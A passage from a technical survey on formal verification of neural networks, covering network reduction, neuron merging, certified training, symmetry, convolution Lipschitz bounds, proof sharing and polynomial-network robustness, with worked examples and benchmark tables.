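In general, this replaces all the always-on neurons in a layer with one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer, so it removes the most neurons when the next layer is small. Suppose each hidden layer has 500 neurons, of which 200 are always off, 250 always on and 50 unstable, and the network has ten outputs. The last hidden layer shrinks to 50 + 10 = 60 neurons. The layer before it then feeds 60 neurons instead of 500, so it shrinks to 50 + 60 = 110, and the one before that shrinks to 160. This is why Zhong and colleagues start at the output and work backwards.

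Exact reduction makes each bound faster to compute, but all 50 unstable neurons remain in each layer, so the worst-case number of cases is unchanged. This is consistent with results on 359 robustness problems for twelve image classifiers, where the reduced networks had on average about a tenth as many ReLUs as the originals, but α,β-CROWN ran only 1.52 times faster. With a limit of 300 seconds, it proved 346 problems on the reduced networks and 335 on the originals. The table shows five of the twelve networks, with average times for the problems that α,β-CROWN finished on both versions.

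| Network | Training | ReLUs before | ReLUs after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers of 256 | ordinary | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 s | 89.8 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 s | 26.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | adversarial | 62,464 | 6,495 | 26.9 s | 20.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | ordinary | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 s | 30.8 s |
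| CIFAR-100, large residual | adversarial and certified | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

The gain is also modest because the method rewrites convolutions as full matrices, which can take longer to compute. A verifier whose running time depends more heavily on the number of neurons can gain more. For example, PRIMA, an incomplete tool that bounds several neurons jointly, proved none of the 48 problems on the two original CIFAR-100 networks within 2,000 seconds each, but proved 21 on the reduced networks.

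### Stable on a small set or on every input

These savings depend on the small input set of a robustness specification, which allows only slight changes to one image. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) look for neurons that are stable on every possible image, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. The reduced network can then be used for every later query.

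A neuron is unstable if one input turns it on and another turns it off. The algorithm first runs the training images through the network, which quickly shows that many neurons are unstable. It then uses a mixed-integer program to search for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state not yet seen. When no such input exists, all the remaining neurons are stable. On CIFAR-10, the median run was 183 times faster than with an older method, but the largest networks tested had only five layers of 100 neurons or two of 800.

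Ordinarily trained networks had almost no neurons stable everywhere, but training with an ℓ₁ penalty produced more. The penalty is based on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so it pushes many of them towards zero. On sufficiently large MNIST networks trained this way, Serra and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the neurons and 40 percent of the connections, with the same accuracy as networks trained without the penalty.

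They also compared the result with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first. Exact compression removed some connections without any effect, even though their weights were so large that magnitude pruning would have kept them until 99 percent of all connections were gone. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be removed.

A faster method skips the mixed-integer program and treats every neuron that never changed state on the training images as stable. About 1 percent of these neurons did change state on the test images, so they were unstable. The true share of unstable neurons may be higher, because the test images are also only a sample. An error of this size may not matter for compression, but wrongly removing a single neuron is enough to invalidate a proof.

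### Merging neurons so that the error goes one way

Approximate reduction can remove unstable neurons, which exact reduction cannot. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under an upper limit, so does the original's.

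Take three neurons from their example, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and let the output be their sum:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), f = v₁ + v₂ + v₃.

The specification is f ≤ 10. We merge the neurons by taking the largest weight for each input, which is 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and adding up the output weights. This gives the small network 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Because the inputs are not negative, 4x₁ − x₂ is at least as large as each of the three original sums, so the small network's output is at least f.

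A verifier applied to this one-neuron network finds a maximum of 12 at (1, 0), which breaks the limit. The original network gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 at the same point, so this is a spurious counterexample, caused by the merging. To decide which neuron to separate again, Elboher and colleagues multiply two differences for each original neuron. One is how far an input weight moved during merging, and the other is how far the neuron's value at the counterexample moved. The largest such product is 3 × 3 = 9 for v₁, 0 for v₂ and 2 × 2 = 4 for v₃, so v₁ becomes a separate neuron again. The new network is

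ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

This network's maximum is 1 + 8 = 9, so it meets the specification, and therefore the original does too. The proof involved two unstable neurons instead of three. If the limit had been 8, a further refinement would have restored the original network, whose maximum is 7. The procedure always ends if the underlying verifier does, because in the worst case it returns to the full network.

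The rule requires non-negative inputs. For example, at x₁ = x₂ = −1, the original network gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, but the merged network gives 0. Later layers meet this condition because they receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative. The first layer can meet it if we shift its inputs and adjust the biases.

The rule also requires that raising a neuron's value raises the output. In most networks, raising a neuron's value raises some later neurons and lowers others, so the method first copies each neuron up to four times and divides its outgoing connections among the copies. It then merges only copies that affect the output in the same direction, and uses the smallest weight instead of the largest where raising the neuron lowers the output. An ACAS Xu network can grow from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200 before any merging.

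In tests on ACAS Xu with the verifier Marabou, the best strategy was to merge neurons as much as possible at the start, leaving at most four per layer, and then refine. Elboher and colleagues report that this was significantly faster than Marabou alone in most cases. However, in the runs that finished, the network on which Marabou reached its answer averaged 269 nodes, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs. The reduction was only 13 percent because most of the merging offset the growth from copying neurons.

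Later methods use different criteria to choose which neurons to merge. *DeepAbstract* (2020) groups neurons that behave similarly on sample inputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons during verification according to their computed output bounds, and also uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels in convolutional networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) connects abstraction with proof production.

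### Training with stability in mind

Instead of looking for stable neurons after training, Kai Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reward them during training. Their ReLU-stability loss computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input and adds the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If a neuron is stable, l and u do not have opposite signs, and the penalty is at most −0.76. If it is unstable, l·u is negative, and the penalty rises towards 1 as l·u decreases. The penalty is about 0.96 for l = −1 and u = 3, and about −0.60 for l = −0.1 and u = 3. It changes about nine times as fast with l·u in the second example as in the first, so training acts most strongly on neurons that are already close to stable.

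Xiao and colleagues found that sparser weights alone made some previously intractable verification problems tractable. Adding the stability loss made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The two methods are related because fewer and smaller weights also narrow the ranges that the loss is meant to keep on one side of zero.

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each training step computes an interval for each neuron over a small box around the training image. It then penalises the network if the worst scores within these intervals would change its answer. Training therefore favours weights for which interval arithmetic gives tight bounds.

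Penalising the interval bound during training can restrict what the network computes. The hand-checked network has a true maximum of 2 and an interval bound of 4. The network g = 2·ReLU(x₁) also has a maximum of 2, but its interval bound is 2 and it has one unstable neuron instead of two. The penalty would therefore favour g, which ignores x₂. At (0, 1) the first network outputs 1 and g outputs 0, so g will be less accurate if the task depends on that difference.

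The table of reduced networks gives upper limits on the share of ReLUs that are unstable, because a reduced network still contains all the unstable ones. On average, at most 2.5 percent were unstable in the large CIFAR-100 network, which was trained with a mixture of adversarial and certified methods. The limit is 6.8 percent for the MNIST network with certified training, and 65 and 53 percent for the table's two networks with ordinary training. These networks also differ in architecture and input set, so the differences can't be attributed to training alone. A CIFAR-10 network outside the table had at most 9 percent unstable ReLUs, even with ordinary training.

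### One architecture trained three ways

The CORA benchmark in the 2025 competition keeps the architecture fixed. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on three image datasets with three methods: ordinary training, interval bound propagation, and set-based training, which passes zonotopes through the network instead of intervals. The time limits are deliberately short.

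| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 21 | 131 | 28 |
| PyRAT | 20 | 128 | 32 |
| CORA | 19 | 124 | 37 |
| NNV | 19 | 57 | 104 |
| nnenum | 19 | 4 | 157 |

The published totals combine all three training methods, so they do not show which one helped most. They do show that being easy to verify is different from being robust. At least 131 of the 180 specifications are false, and no improvement in verification can prove those. Although nnenum found only 4 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 131, the tools proved nearly the same number of specifications, probably because most of the true ones are easy to prove. Two of the training methods aim for this, but confirming the explanation would require a breakdown by training method.

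Another 2025 benchmark applies certified training to control. Its designers trained a quadrotor's controller together with a Lyapunov function to prove its stability, using a method that includes branch and bound in the training. α,β-CROWN proved the specification in 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples in the other 12. The network has 275 parameters and six inputs, so these results are little evidence about large classifiers, but the counterexamples show that certified training does not guarantee that every specification will hold.

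### Is the verified network a weaker one?

Exact reduction and sound merging create a smaller network only for the proof, and the original remains in use. A common objection to reducing or training a network before verifying it is that this verifies a different and worse network than the one people wanted, but that is mistaken for these two methods.

For pruned or specially trained networks, the objection is partly right. The proof applies to the new network, so that is the one to deploy, and its accuracy matters. The loss of accuracy can be large, as with the easily verified network of 107,496 ReLUs, which classified only 29 percent of images correctly. It can also be small, as in the vision-transformer benchmark, where the network trained with a light interval penalty classified 62.2 percent of images correctly and the other network 59.8 percent, although the two also differ in depth and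 in the distance used for training.

A fair comparison of the new network with the best ordinary alternative reports each network's accuracy on unchanged images and the share of images on which it is proved correct and robust. In MNIST experiments at a distance of 0.1, Salman and colleagues used an exact solver to show that the network trained for verification, using a linear relaxation, was both correct and robust on 85.55 percent of test images. The network trained with adversarial examples could reach at most 83.75 percent with any verifier.

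### When a proof carries over to the original

| Change to the network | Does a proof carry over? | Does a counterexample carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal of stable neurons | Yes, on the input set used to find them | Yes, on the same set |
| Merging that never lowers the output | Yes, for upper limits | Only if the original also breaks the limit there |
| Removal based on sample inputs | No | Only if the original also breaks the limit there |
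| Pruning or retraining | No, unless a bound on the difference is known | Only if the original also breaks the limit there |

Even an exact reduction is only guaranteed to match the original network on the input set used to compute it. In the worked layer, the neuron a₁ is off everywhere on the square but turns on at (3, 1), where the original network gives y₁ = 2 and the reduced network gives y₁ = 1. A reduced network remains valid on any subset of the original set, so a branch-and-bound search can reduce once and use the result in every branch. A robustness query at a larger distance includes inputs outside that set, so it needs a new reduction.

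A proof about a pruned network can also apply to the original network if we can bound how far their outputs differ over the whole input set. Equal accuracy on test images does not give such a bound. Suppose the first neuron of the hand-checked network had a third input x₃, between −1 and 1, with a weight of 0.01. Deleting this weight changes the neuron's output, and therefore f, by at most 0.01. Since the pruned network satisfies f ≤ 2, the original satisfies f ≤ 2.01, which is enough to prove f ≤ 2.5.

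These arguments all assume real-number arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues note that their implementation computes the merged weights in floating point, which introduces rounding errors, so any margin for rounding must also cover the errors from the reduction.

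## Using symmetry to avoid repeated work

Symmetry lets a verifier check fewer cases, because a proof for one input may also hold for its mirror image or for the same values in a different order. Many networks for graphs and molecules have such symmetries by design, and the layers of an image classifier have some too.

### When one proof covers several cases

A symmetry group is a set of transformations, such as the four rotations of a square image by multiples of 90 degrees, that contains every combination of its members and the reverse of each one. Bao and Song (2019), in *Equivariant Neural Networks and Equivarification*, call a network f equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. The network is invariant if f(gx) = f(x). Their example is a classifier that outputs both a digit and the angle by which its picture is turned. Turning the picture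 another 90 degrees must leave the digit unchanged and add 90 degrees to the angle.

A verifier can use a symmetry only if the network f is equivariant and the transformations map both the input set and the set of allowed outputs onto themselves. It then needs to check only a region that contains at least one transformed version of every input. Any other input has the form gr, where g is one of the transformations and r is in that region. Its output is g f(r), which is allowed if f(r) is.

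The condition on the outputs is easy to overlook, but without it, checking half the square can miss a violation. In the hand-checked network, the reflection that replaces x₂ by −x₂ swaps h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The specification h₁ ≤ 1.5 holds on the lower half of the square, where x₂ ≤ 0 and h₁ is at most 1. By reflection, this shows only that h₂ ≤ 1.5 on the upper half, where h₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1) and violates the specification. The original specification, h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.5, avoids this problem because swapping h₁ and h₂ leaves it unchanged.

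We can check for the symmetry using the weights. Let S be the matrix that changes the sign of x₂, P the matrix that swaps the neurons, and W₁ the hidden weights, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Then W₁S and PW₁ both have rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so reflecting the input has the same effect as swapping the neurons. Both output weights are 1, so the swap leaves f unchanged. This test works because the same ReLU applies to every neuron, so swapping neurons before or after it gives the same result. Changing a neuron's sign before the ReLU is different from changing it after, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

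### Searching one representative region

Input splitting with the triangle relaxation needed five bounds to prove f ≤ 2.5 on the whole square, but it needs only three on the upper half. The bound for the upper half is 8/3, which is above 2.5, so we split that half at x₁ = 0. The bound is then 1 on the left quarter and exactly 2.5 on the right quarter.

Interchangeable inputs can save much more work. Suppose ten identical sensors feed a network whose output does not depend on their order. We can then require x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x₁₀, which reduces the volume of the input set by a factor of 10! = 3,628,800. The number of cells in a grid falls by less, because a cell in which several sensors have the same range has fewer distinct reorderings.

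| Ranges per sensor | All cells | Cells after ordering | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 286 | about 3,700 times |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 | about 108,000 times |
| 100 | 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | about 2.3 million times |

The nine ordering conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear or mixed-integer program can include them directly. They don't help bound propagation on boxes at first, because the smallest box around the ordered region is the original box. But after the verifier splits the input box, it can discard every smaller box that contains no correctly ordered point, such as one with x₁ above 1/2 and x₂ below 1/2.

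Symmetry can also reduce the number of combinations of neuron states to check. Suppose 20 neurons each compare one input with the average of all 20, so neuron i computes ReLU(xᵢ − average). Every neuron depends on every input, so sparsity doesn't help, and there are up to 2²⁰ combinations. If the rest of the specification is also symmetric, only the number of active neurons matters, which leaves at most 21 cases.

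Adding a symmetry to a network can make it harder to verify. Bao and Song run any given network F on all four rotations of an image and keep the results in order:

F̂(x) = (F(x), F(g⁻¹x), F(g⁻²x), F(g⁻³x)).

Rotating the image shifts the results by one place, so F̂ is exactly equivariant whatever F computes. A version trained on MNIST identified both the digit and the angle for 96.8 percent of randomly rotated test images. The four copies share their weights, so F̂ needs no more parameters than F, but it has four times as many neurons. If the specification compares the results of all four copies, n unstable neurons can become 4n. The worst case then rises from 2ⁿ to 2⁴ⁿ combinations, while the symmetry shrinks the input set only by a factor of four.

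### Transferring a certificate

The input set in a local robustness problem is rarely symmetric. For example, the images within a small distance of a photograph usually do not include its mirror image, so the verifier cannot use mirror symmetry to reduce the region it searches.

A finished certificate can still apply to transformed inputs. Suppose the network is equivariant, the transformation g preserves distances, and a verifier has proved the network robust within ε of x. Every input within ε of gx has the form gy, where y is within ε of x. The network's answer for gy is the transformed answer for y, so the network is also robust within ε of gx. For the ten sensors, one proof at a point with ten different readings therefore covers all 3,628,800 reorderings of that point.

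Some points allow both savings. If exactly three of the ten readings are equal, 3! = 6 reorderings leave the point unchanged. The verifier can then search one sixth of the input set, and the proof applies to 10!/6 = 604,800 distinct points.

How well a certificate transfers to a reordered or rotated input also depends on how we measure distance. Reordering inputs preserves all the usual distances, but rotating points in a plane preserves only the Euclidean one. If each coordinate may change by up to 0.1, the allowed changes form a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. The largest upright square inside that diamond allows changes of only about 0.07 per coordinate, so the transferred certificate is weaker.

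### Graphs, point clouds and molecules

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) considers problems in which symmetry is part of the task, such as those on graphs, molecules and point clouds (sets of points in space). Ordinary distances can be misleading for such data. For example, renumbering the nodes of the four-node path 1–2–3–4 can turn it into 2–4–1–3. The two paths share no numbered edges, so they differ at all six possible edges when compared edge by edge, although the graph is the same.

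If the network is equivariant under renumbering, a certificate that allows one edge to change also applies to the renumbered graph, even when renumbering appears to change more than one edge. The certificate also covers graphs that differ from the original by a renumbering and one changed edge, since we can undo the renumbering and then use the original certificate.

For some of these tasks, the output should change with the input rather than stay the same. If a network predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces. A sensible specification compares the prediction for a rotated and slightly disturbed molecule with the rotated original prediction. If the network is exactly equivariant, a certificate for small disturbances, measured by Euclidean distance, is enough to prove that this specification holds. The transfer argument covers all rotations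 at once, which matters because there are infinitely many and a verifier could not check each one.

### Convolutions and the Fourier transform

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. If the image wraps around at its edges, so that the last column is next to the first, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves, simplifies such a layer because convolution only multiplies each wave by a number.

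For example, the layer yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ on four values arranged in a ring doubles the wave (1, 1, 1, 1) and turns the wave (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros. It multiplies each of the other two waves by a complex number of size √2. The largest factor is 2, which is the layer's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance.

Real layers have several channels, or values at each position, and a convolution can mix the channels of a wave. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves that for an n × n image with m channels, the layer's matrix splits into n² blocks, each m × m. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix becomes 1,024 blocks, each 64 × 64. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the matrix's largest singular value, and the time to compute singular values grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Using the blocks reduces this work by a factor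 of 32⁴, or about a million, and the Fourier transforms add comparatively little.

Some faster estimates of this constant are not sound. Sedghi and colleagues describe an earlier method that rearranges the kernel into a smaller matrix and uses that matrix's largest singular value. In the ring example, the matrix is a single column of two 1s, so the estimate is √2 when the correct value is 2. A robustness proof based on this underestimate could be wrong.

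The Fourier transform helps with each linear layer but not with the whole network, because the ReLU acts on positions instead of waves. A verifier can bound the whole network by multiplying the layers' constants, but this bound is often loose. In a 32-layer classifier that Sedghi and colleagues trained, the constants of the convolutional layers were between 2.5 and 2.8. For a simple chain of ten such layers, the bound would be at least 9,500.

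Limiting each constant to 1 during training lowered the classifier's test error from 6.2 to 5.5 percent, so small constants do not always reduce accuracy. This did not limit the whole network's constant, because the classifier also used batch normalisation, which rescales values between layers. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) uses the same blocks to build layers that preserve Euclidean length.

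Many image classifiers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier result then no longer holds. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats the wrapped layer as an approximation, but its Lipschitz constant can be smaller than that of the zero-padded layer, so a proof cannot rely on it. For the layer yᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ with three inputs, the constant is √3, or about 1.73, with wrapping and about 1.80 with zero padding.

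A larger ring gives a sound bound. We add enough zeros to the input that no original value wraps around onto another, apply the wrapped layer, and keep only the outputs we need. Adding zeros does not change the input's norm, and dropping outputs cannot increase the output's norm, so the constant for the larger ring is at least as large as the true constant. In this example, a ring of four values gives a bound of 2.

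### Smaller semidefinite programs

Symmetry can split an SDP even if every product of variables is present, whereas chordal decomposition relies on some being absent. Gatermann and Parrilo, in *Symmetry groups, semidefinite programs, and sums of squares*, start with any matrix that meets the constraints, apply every transformation in the symmetry group to it, and average the results. The problem is convex and symmetric, so the average also meets the constraints and has the same objective value. The solver can therefore search only the matrices that the symmetry leaves unchanged, without loosening the bound.

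The SDP for the hand-checked network has a 5 × 5 matrix indexed by 1, x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂. The reflection leaves 1, x₁ and h₁ + h₂ unchanged but reverses the signs of x₂ and h₁ − h₂. In a symmetric solution, the entry for the product of an unchanged quantity and a reversed one equals its own negative, so it is zero. The matrix therefore splits into a 3 × 3 and a 2 × 2 block, with 9 independent entries instead of 15, and the bound is still 1 + √2.

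The earlier proof of this bound splits in the same way. Its two squares, (2h₁ − z₁ − √2)² and (2h₂ − z₂ − √2)², add up to

2(h₁ + h₂ − x₁ − √2)² + 2(h₁ − h₂ − x₂)².

The first term contains only quantities that the reflection leaves unchanged, and the second only those it reverses. The second term is necessary even though f is unchanged. Gatermann and Parrilo warn against keeping only invariant terms, and give an invariant polynomial that is a sum of squares but not a sum of squares of invariant polynomials.

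Larger groups can produce many identical blocks, of which the solver needs only one. If a network had 500 interchangeable inputs with one neuron each, the matrix would shrink from size 1,001 to one block of size 3 and one of size 2. For polynomials of degree 8 in ten variables that stay the same when any variable changes sign, Gatermann and Parrilo reduce a matrix of size 715 to one block of size 55, 45 blocks of size 10 and 210 of size 1. If the work grows with the cube of the size, it falls by a factor of about 1,700. *Symmetry in semidefinite programs* (Vallentin, 2007) explains how to find the blocks for a general finite group.

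The averaging argument applies to the convex relaxation, not to the original problem. Another of Gatermann and Parrilo's examples is

x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ − 4xyz + x + y + z,

which does not change if we reorder the variables. Its minimum is about −2.11, at (0.988, −1.102, −1.102) and the reorderings of that point. If we searched only the points with x = y = z, we would find a minimum of about −0.87 and claim a false lower bound.

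Robustness problems often lack the symmetry that these reductions need. When the input is an ordinary photograph, each pixel can vary within a range around its own value, so the SDP has a different constraint for each pixel and usually no usable symmetry.

### What breaks exact symmetry

Zero padding changes a layer's output at the edges. With the layer yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ and zeros outside the image, the input (0, 1, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 0, 0), but (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Moving the signal by one place changes the sum of the outputs from 2 to 1.

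Pooling can break some shift symmetries and preserve others. A layer that takes the larger value in each pair turns (0, 1, 1, 0) into (1, 1), but turns the shifted input (0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1), which is not a shift of (1, 1). If the image wraps around, shifting the input by two places shifts the output by one, because whole pairs move together. Summing over all positions gives the same result under every wraparound shift.

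Rounding breaks symmetries that hold exactly in real arithmetic, because reordering the inputs can change the rounded sums. A certificate transferred to the deployed network needs a margin for this difference.

Training on rotated or reflected examples usually makes a network only approximately symmetric. Suppose we change one weight of the hand-checked network, so that

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.9x₂).

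The maximum of f on the lower half of the square is 2, but f = 2.1 at (1, 1). A verifier that checked only the lower half and assumed symmetry would wrongly report that f ≤ 2.05. It could still use the approximate symmetry if it had a bound on the error. Here, reflection changes the output by at most 0.2, so f ≤ 2 on the lower half implies f ≤ 2.2 on the upper half. If reflection changes each of a classifier's scores by up to δ, the difference between two scores can shrink by up to 2δ. Finding a δ that holds for the whole input set is itself a verification problem.

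Training can also produce approximate symmetries that a proof can use. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied small networks trained to combine two elements of a group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. There are 120 reorderings and 14,400 pairs, few enough to test them all. The networks were approximately equivariant in each input. A proof based on this structure took about a third as long as testing every pair, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks.

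A compact proof is one that takes less work than checking every input. Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for such proofs on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked. One of the main obstacles was that small errors with no known pattern added up.

### Transformations described by one number

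A blurred photograph should usually get the same label as the original, but blurring is rarely an exact symmetry of the network. A verifier can instead represent the transformation with a few numbers and check all their values. VeriS, the method in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, uses a single number z to set the strength of the change. It adds a small network in front of the original to turn z into the changed input, so existing tools can verify the combined network, whose only input is z.

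In one of the paper's examples, an echo changes the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) to (1, 2.5, 4, 3) at full strength. At strength z, the signal is

(1, 2 + 0.5z, 3 + z, 4 − z).

The last two values always add up to 7. If a verifier described the same changes with a separate range for each value, it would allow both to be 4. It could then report a counterexample that no echo produces.

The experiments covered speech commands, heart signals and images, with a time limit of 30 or 60 seconds per problem. The table shows the results with NeuralSAT as the verifier.

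| Change | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, echoes and blurs | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time warps | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |

VeriS proves 64 percent of the specifications. The 78 percent reported as verified in the paper's summary also includes counterexamples. On the filters, echoes and blurs, the version with a separate range for each input value produced no proofs and 3,546 counterexamples, which do not necessarily correspond to real filters.

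Having only one input also favours input splitting. With high-pass filters, α,β-CROWN solved 95 percent of the problems by splitting z but only 34 percent by splitting neurons.

Time warps are harder because they move values to different positions. VeriS uses three ReLUs to compute a weight for each pair of old and new positions. A speech signal with 4,000 values has 16 million pairs, so the added network has about 48 million neurons. The first version computed these weights with absolute values and solved none of the time-warp problems. Replacing |x| by ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and merging some linear steps raised the number solved to 947.

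These proofs cover much less than ordinary robustness proofs. Each applies to one signal and one filter or distortion pattern, and only the strength can vary. A proof for blur at 45 degrees does not cover blur at 40 degrees, or blur combined with noise.

### Sharing proofs between similar queries

Even without a symmetry, two queries can produce similar ranges inside a network. Proof sharing stores a template, a box of neuron ranges at some layer. The verifier has already proved that every point in the box leads to the required output. If a new query's ranges at that layer lie inside the box, the verifier can stop there. For example, a template that allows ranges of [0, 2] and [0, 1] for two neurons covers a query with ranges of [0.3, 1.4] and [0, 0.8]. The method is sound because the verifier checks every match.

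The possible speedup depends on the template's layer. If all layers take equal time and a template at layer 2 of 7 covers every query, verification can be at most 3.5 times faster. If the template covers only 80 percent of queries, the limit falls to about 2.3 times. Building templates and comparing queries with them also takes time, so a poor template can make verification slower.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on robustness to changes in any three pixels. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 80 million such triples. Two existing tools group the triples into larger sets of pixels, because a proof for a larger set covers every triple inside it. This still produces many similar queries, and the experiments used 75,000 for each of ten images.

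They compared their method, FastCert, with an existing rule that always uses one template at layers 2 and 3. FastCert tries 200 queries per image, estimates which templates would save time, and switches sharing off if none would. The table gives some results for queries from one of the two tools, with bounds computed using zonotopes. A speed below 1 means verification was slower than without templates.

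| Network | Queries covered, fixed rule | Speed, fixed rule | Queries covered, FastCert | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training, large | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training, large | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

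Over all 48 combinations of network, tool and bounding method, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed rule. Where sharing could not help, FastCert slowed verification by an average of 1.6 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for the fixed rule. Its largest speedup over no sharing was 2.10 times. Fischer and colleagues reported speedups of up to 2.9 times in 2022, but for a different set of queries.

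Das and colleagues attribute most of the variation to which neurons are unstable. If one query makes neuron 5 unstable and another makes neuron 9 unstable, a template that covers both queries must allow both neurons to be unstable. As a template covers more varied queries, it includes more unstable neurons, and its bounds become too loose to prove the output condition. Sharing therefore works best when the same neurons stay stable in most queries, which is more common in later layers and often in networks with certified training.

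In the early layers of some CIFAR-10 networks, most neurons stayed stable across queries, but their ranges still differed too much to fit into one template. Convolutional networks gained at most 8 percent because FastCert could use templates only in the late layers, when most of the computation was done. All the shared proofs concerned changes to a single image, and Das and colleagues leave sharing between different images to future work.

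## Using algebra on networks with polynomial activations

If every activation in a network is a polynomial, such as squaring, then each output is a polynomial in the inputs. The inputs where two classes tie form a surface defined by a polynomial equation, and algebraic methods can compute the exact distance from a given input to that surface without relaxations or case splits. Such networks are rarer than ReLU networks, but they are useful for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a network on data it cannot read but allows only additions and multiplications. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) describes an automated way to replace other activations with polynomials for this purpose.

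### Robustness as a distance

In *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) measure changes to the input by Euclidean length. Suppose a classifier assigns class c to the input ξ. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where c ties with another class for the highest score. Because the scores change continuously, the assigned class cannot change within ε of ξ if the boundary is further away than ε. The distance to the boundary is therefore the exact radius of robustness.

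For one rival class, let B(x) be the score of c minus the score of the rival. Where the surface B = 0 is smooth, its nearest point to ξ satisfies

x − ξ + λ∇B(x) = 0

B(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇B(x) lists the slopes of B along each input and is perpendicular to the surface. The first line therefore requires the segment from ξ to x to meet the surface at a right angle, and the unknown λ scales the gradient to match the segment. With n inputs, there are n + 1 equations and n + 1 unknowns. The solutions are called critical points. They include the point on the surface nearest to ξ and any others where the distance to ξ has zero rate of change as x moves along the surface. In the squared version of the hand-checked network, where f = 2.5 is a circle, the critical points for the input (0.5, 0) are (1.118, 0) and (−1.118, 0), at distances 0.618 and 1.618.

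With more than two classes, some points where c ties with a rival are not on the decision boundary, because a third class scores higher than both. To exclude these points exactly, we need one inequality for each remaining class, which raises the number of equations to n + k − 1 for k classes. Alexandr and colleagues prove that we can leave out the inequalities if we take the smallest distance over all rivals. If a third class scored higher than c at the nearest tie point, it would have to tie with c somewhere between ξ and that point, because c scores highest at ξ. That tie would be closer to ξ, which is a contradiction.

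For example, let three classes have the scores 0, x − 2 and 2x − 2, with ξ = 0. The first class wins at ξ. It ties with the second at x = 2, but the third class already scores 2 there. The first class ties with the third at x = 1, so the correct distance is the smaller one, 1.

### Finding every critical point

Homotopy continuation solves a system of polynomial equations F = 0 by gradually deforming a system whose solutions we already know:

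1. Choose a start system G = 0 with known solutions.
2. Form H = γ(1 − t)G + tF, where γ is a random complex number. At t = 0 this has the solutions of G, and at t = 1 those of F.
3. Increase t slightly and predict where each solution moves, using the slope of its path.
4. Correct the prediction with Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations by linear approximations. If it doesn't converge, take a smaller step.
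5. Repeat until t = 1.

With γ = 1, we follow the solutions of x² = 1 + 3t from t = 0, where the equation is x² − 1 = 0, to t = 1, where it is x² − 4 = 0. The path that starts at x = 1 has slope 1.5 there, so the prediction at t = 0.1 is 1.15. One Newton step corrects this to 1.1402, which matches the exact value, √1.3, to four decimals. The path reaches x = 2 at t = 1.

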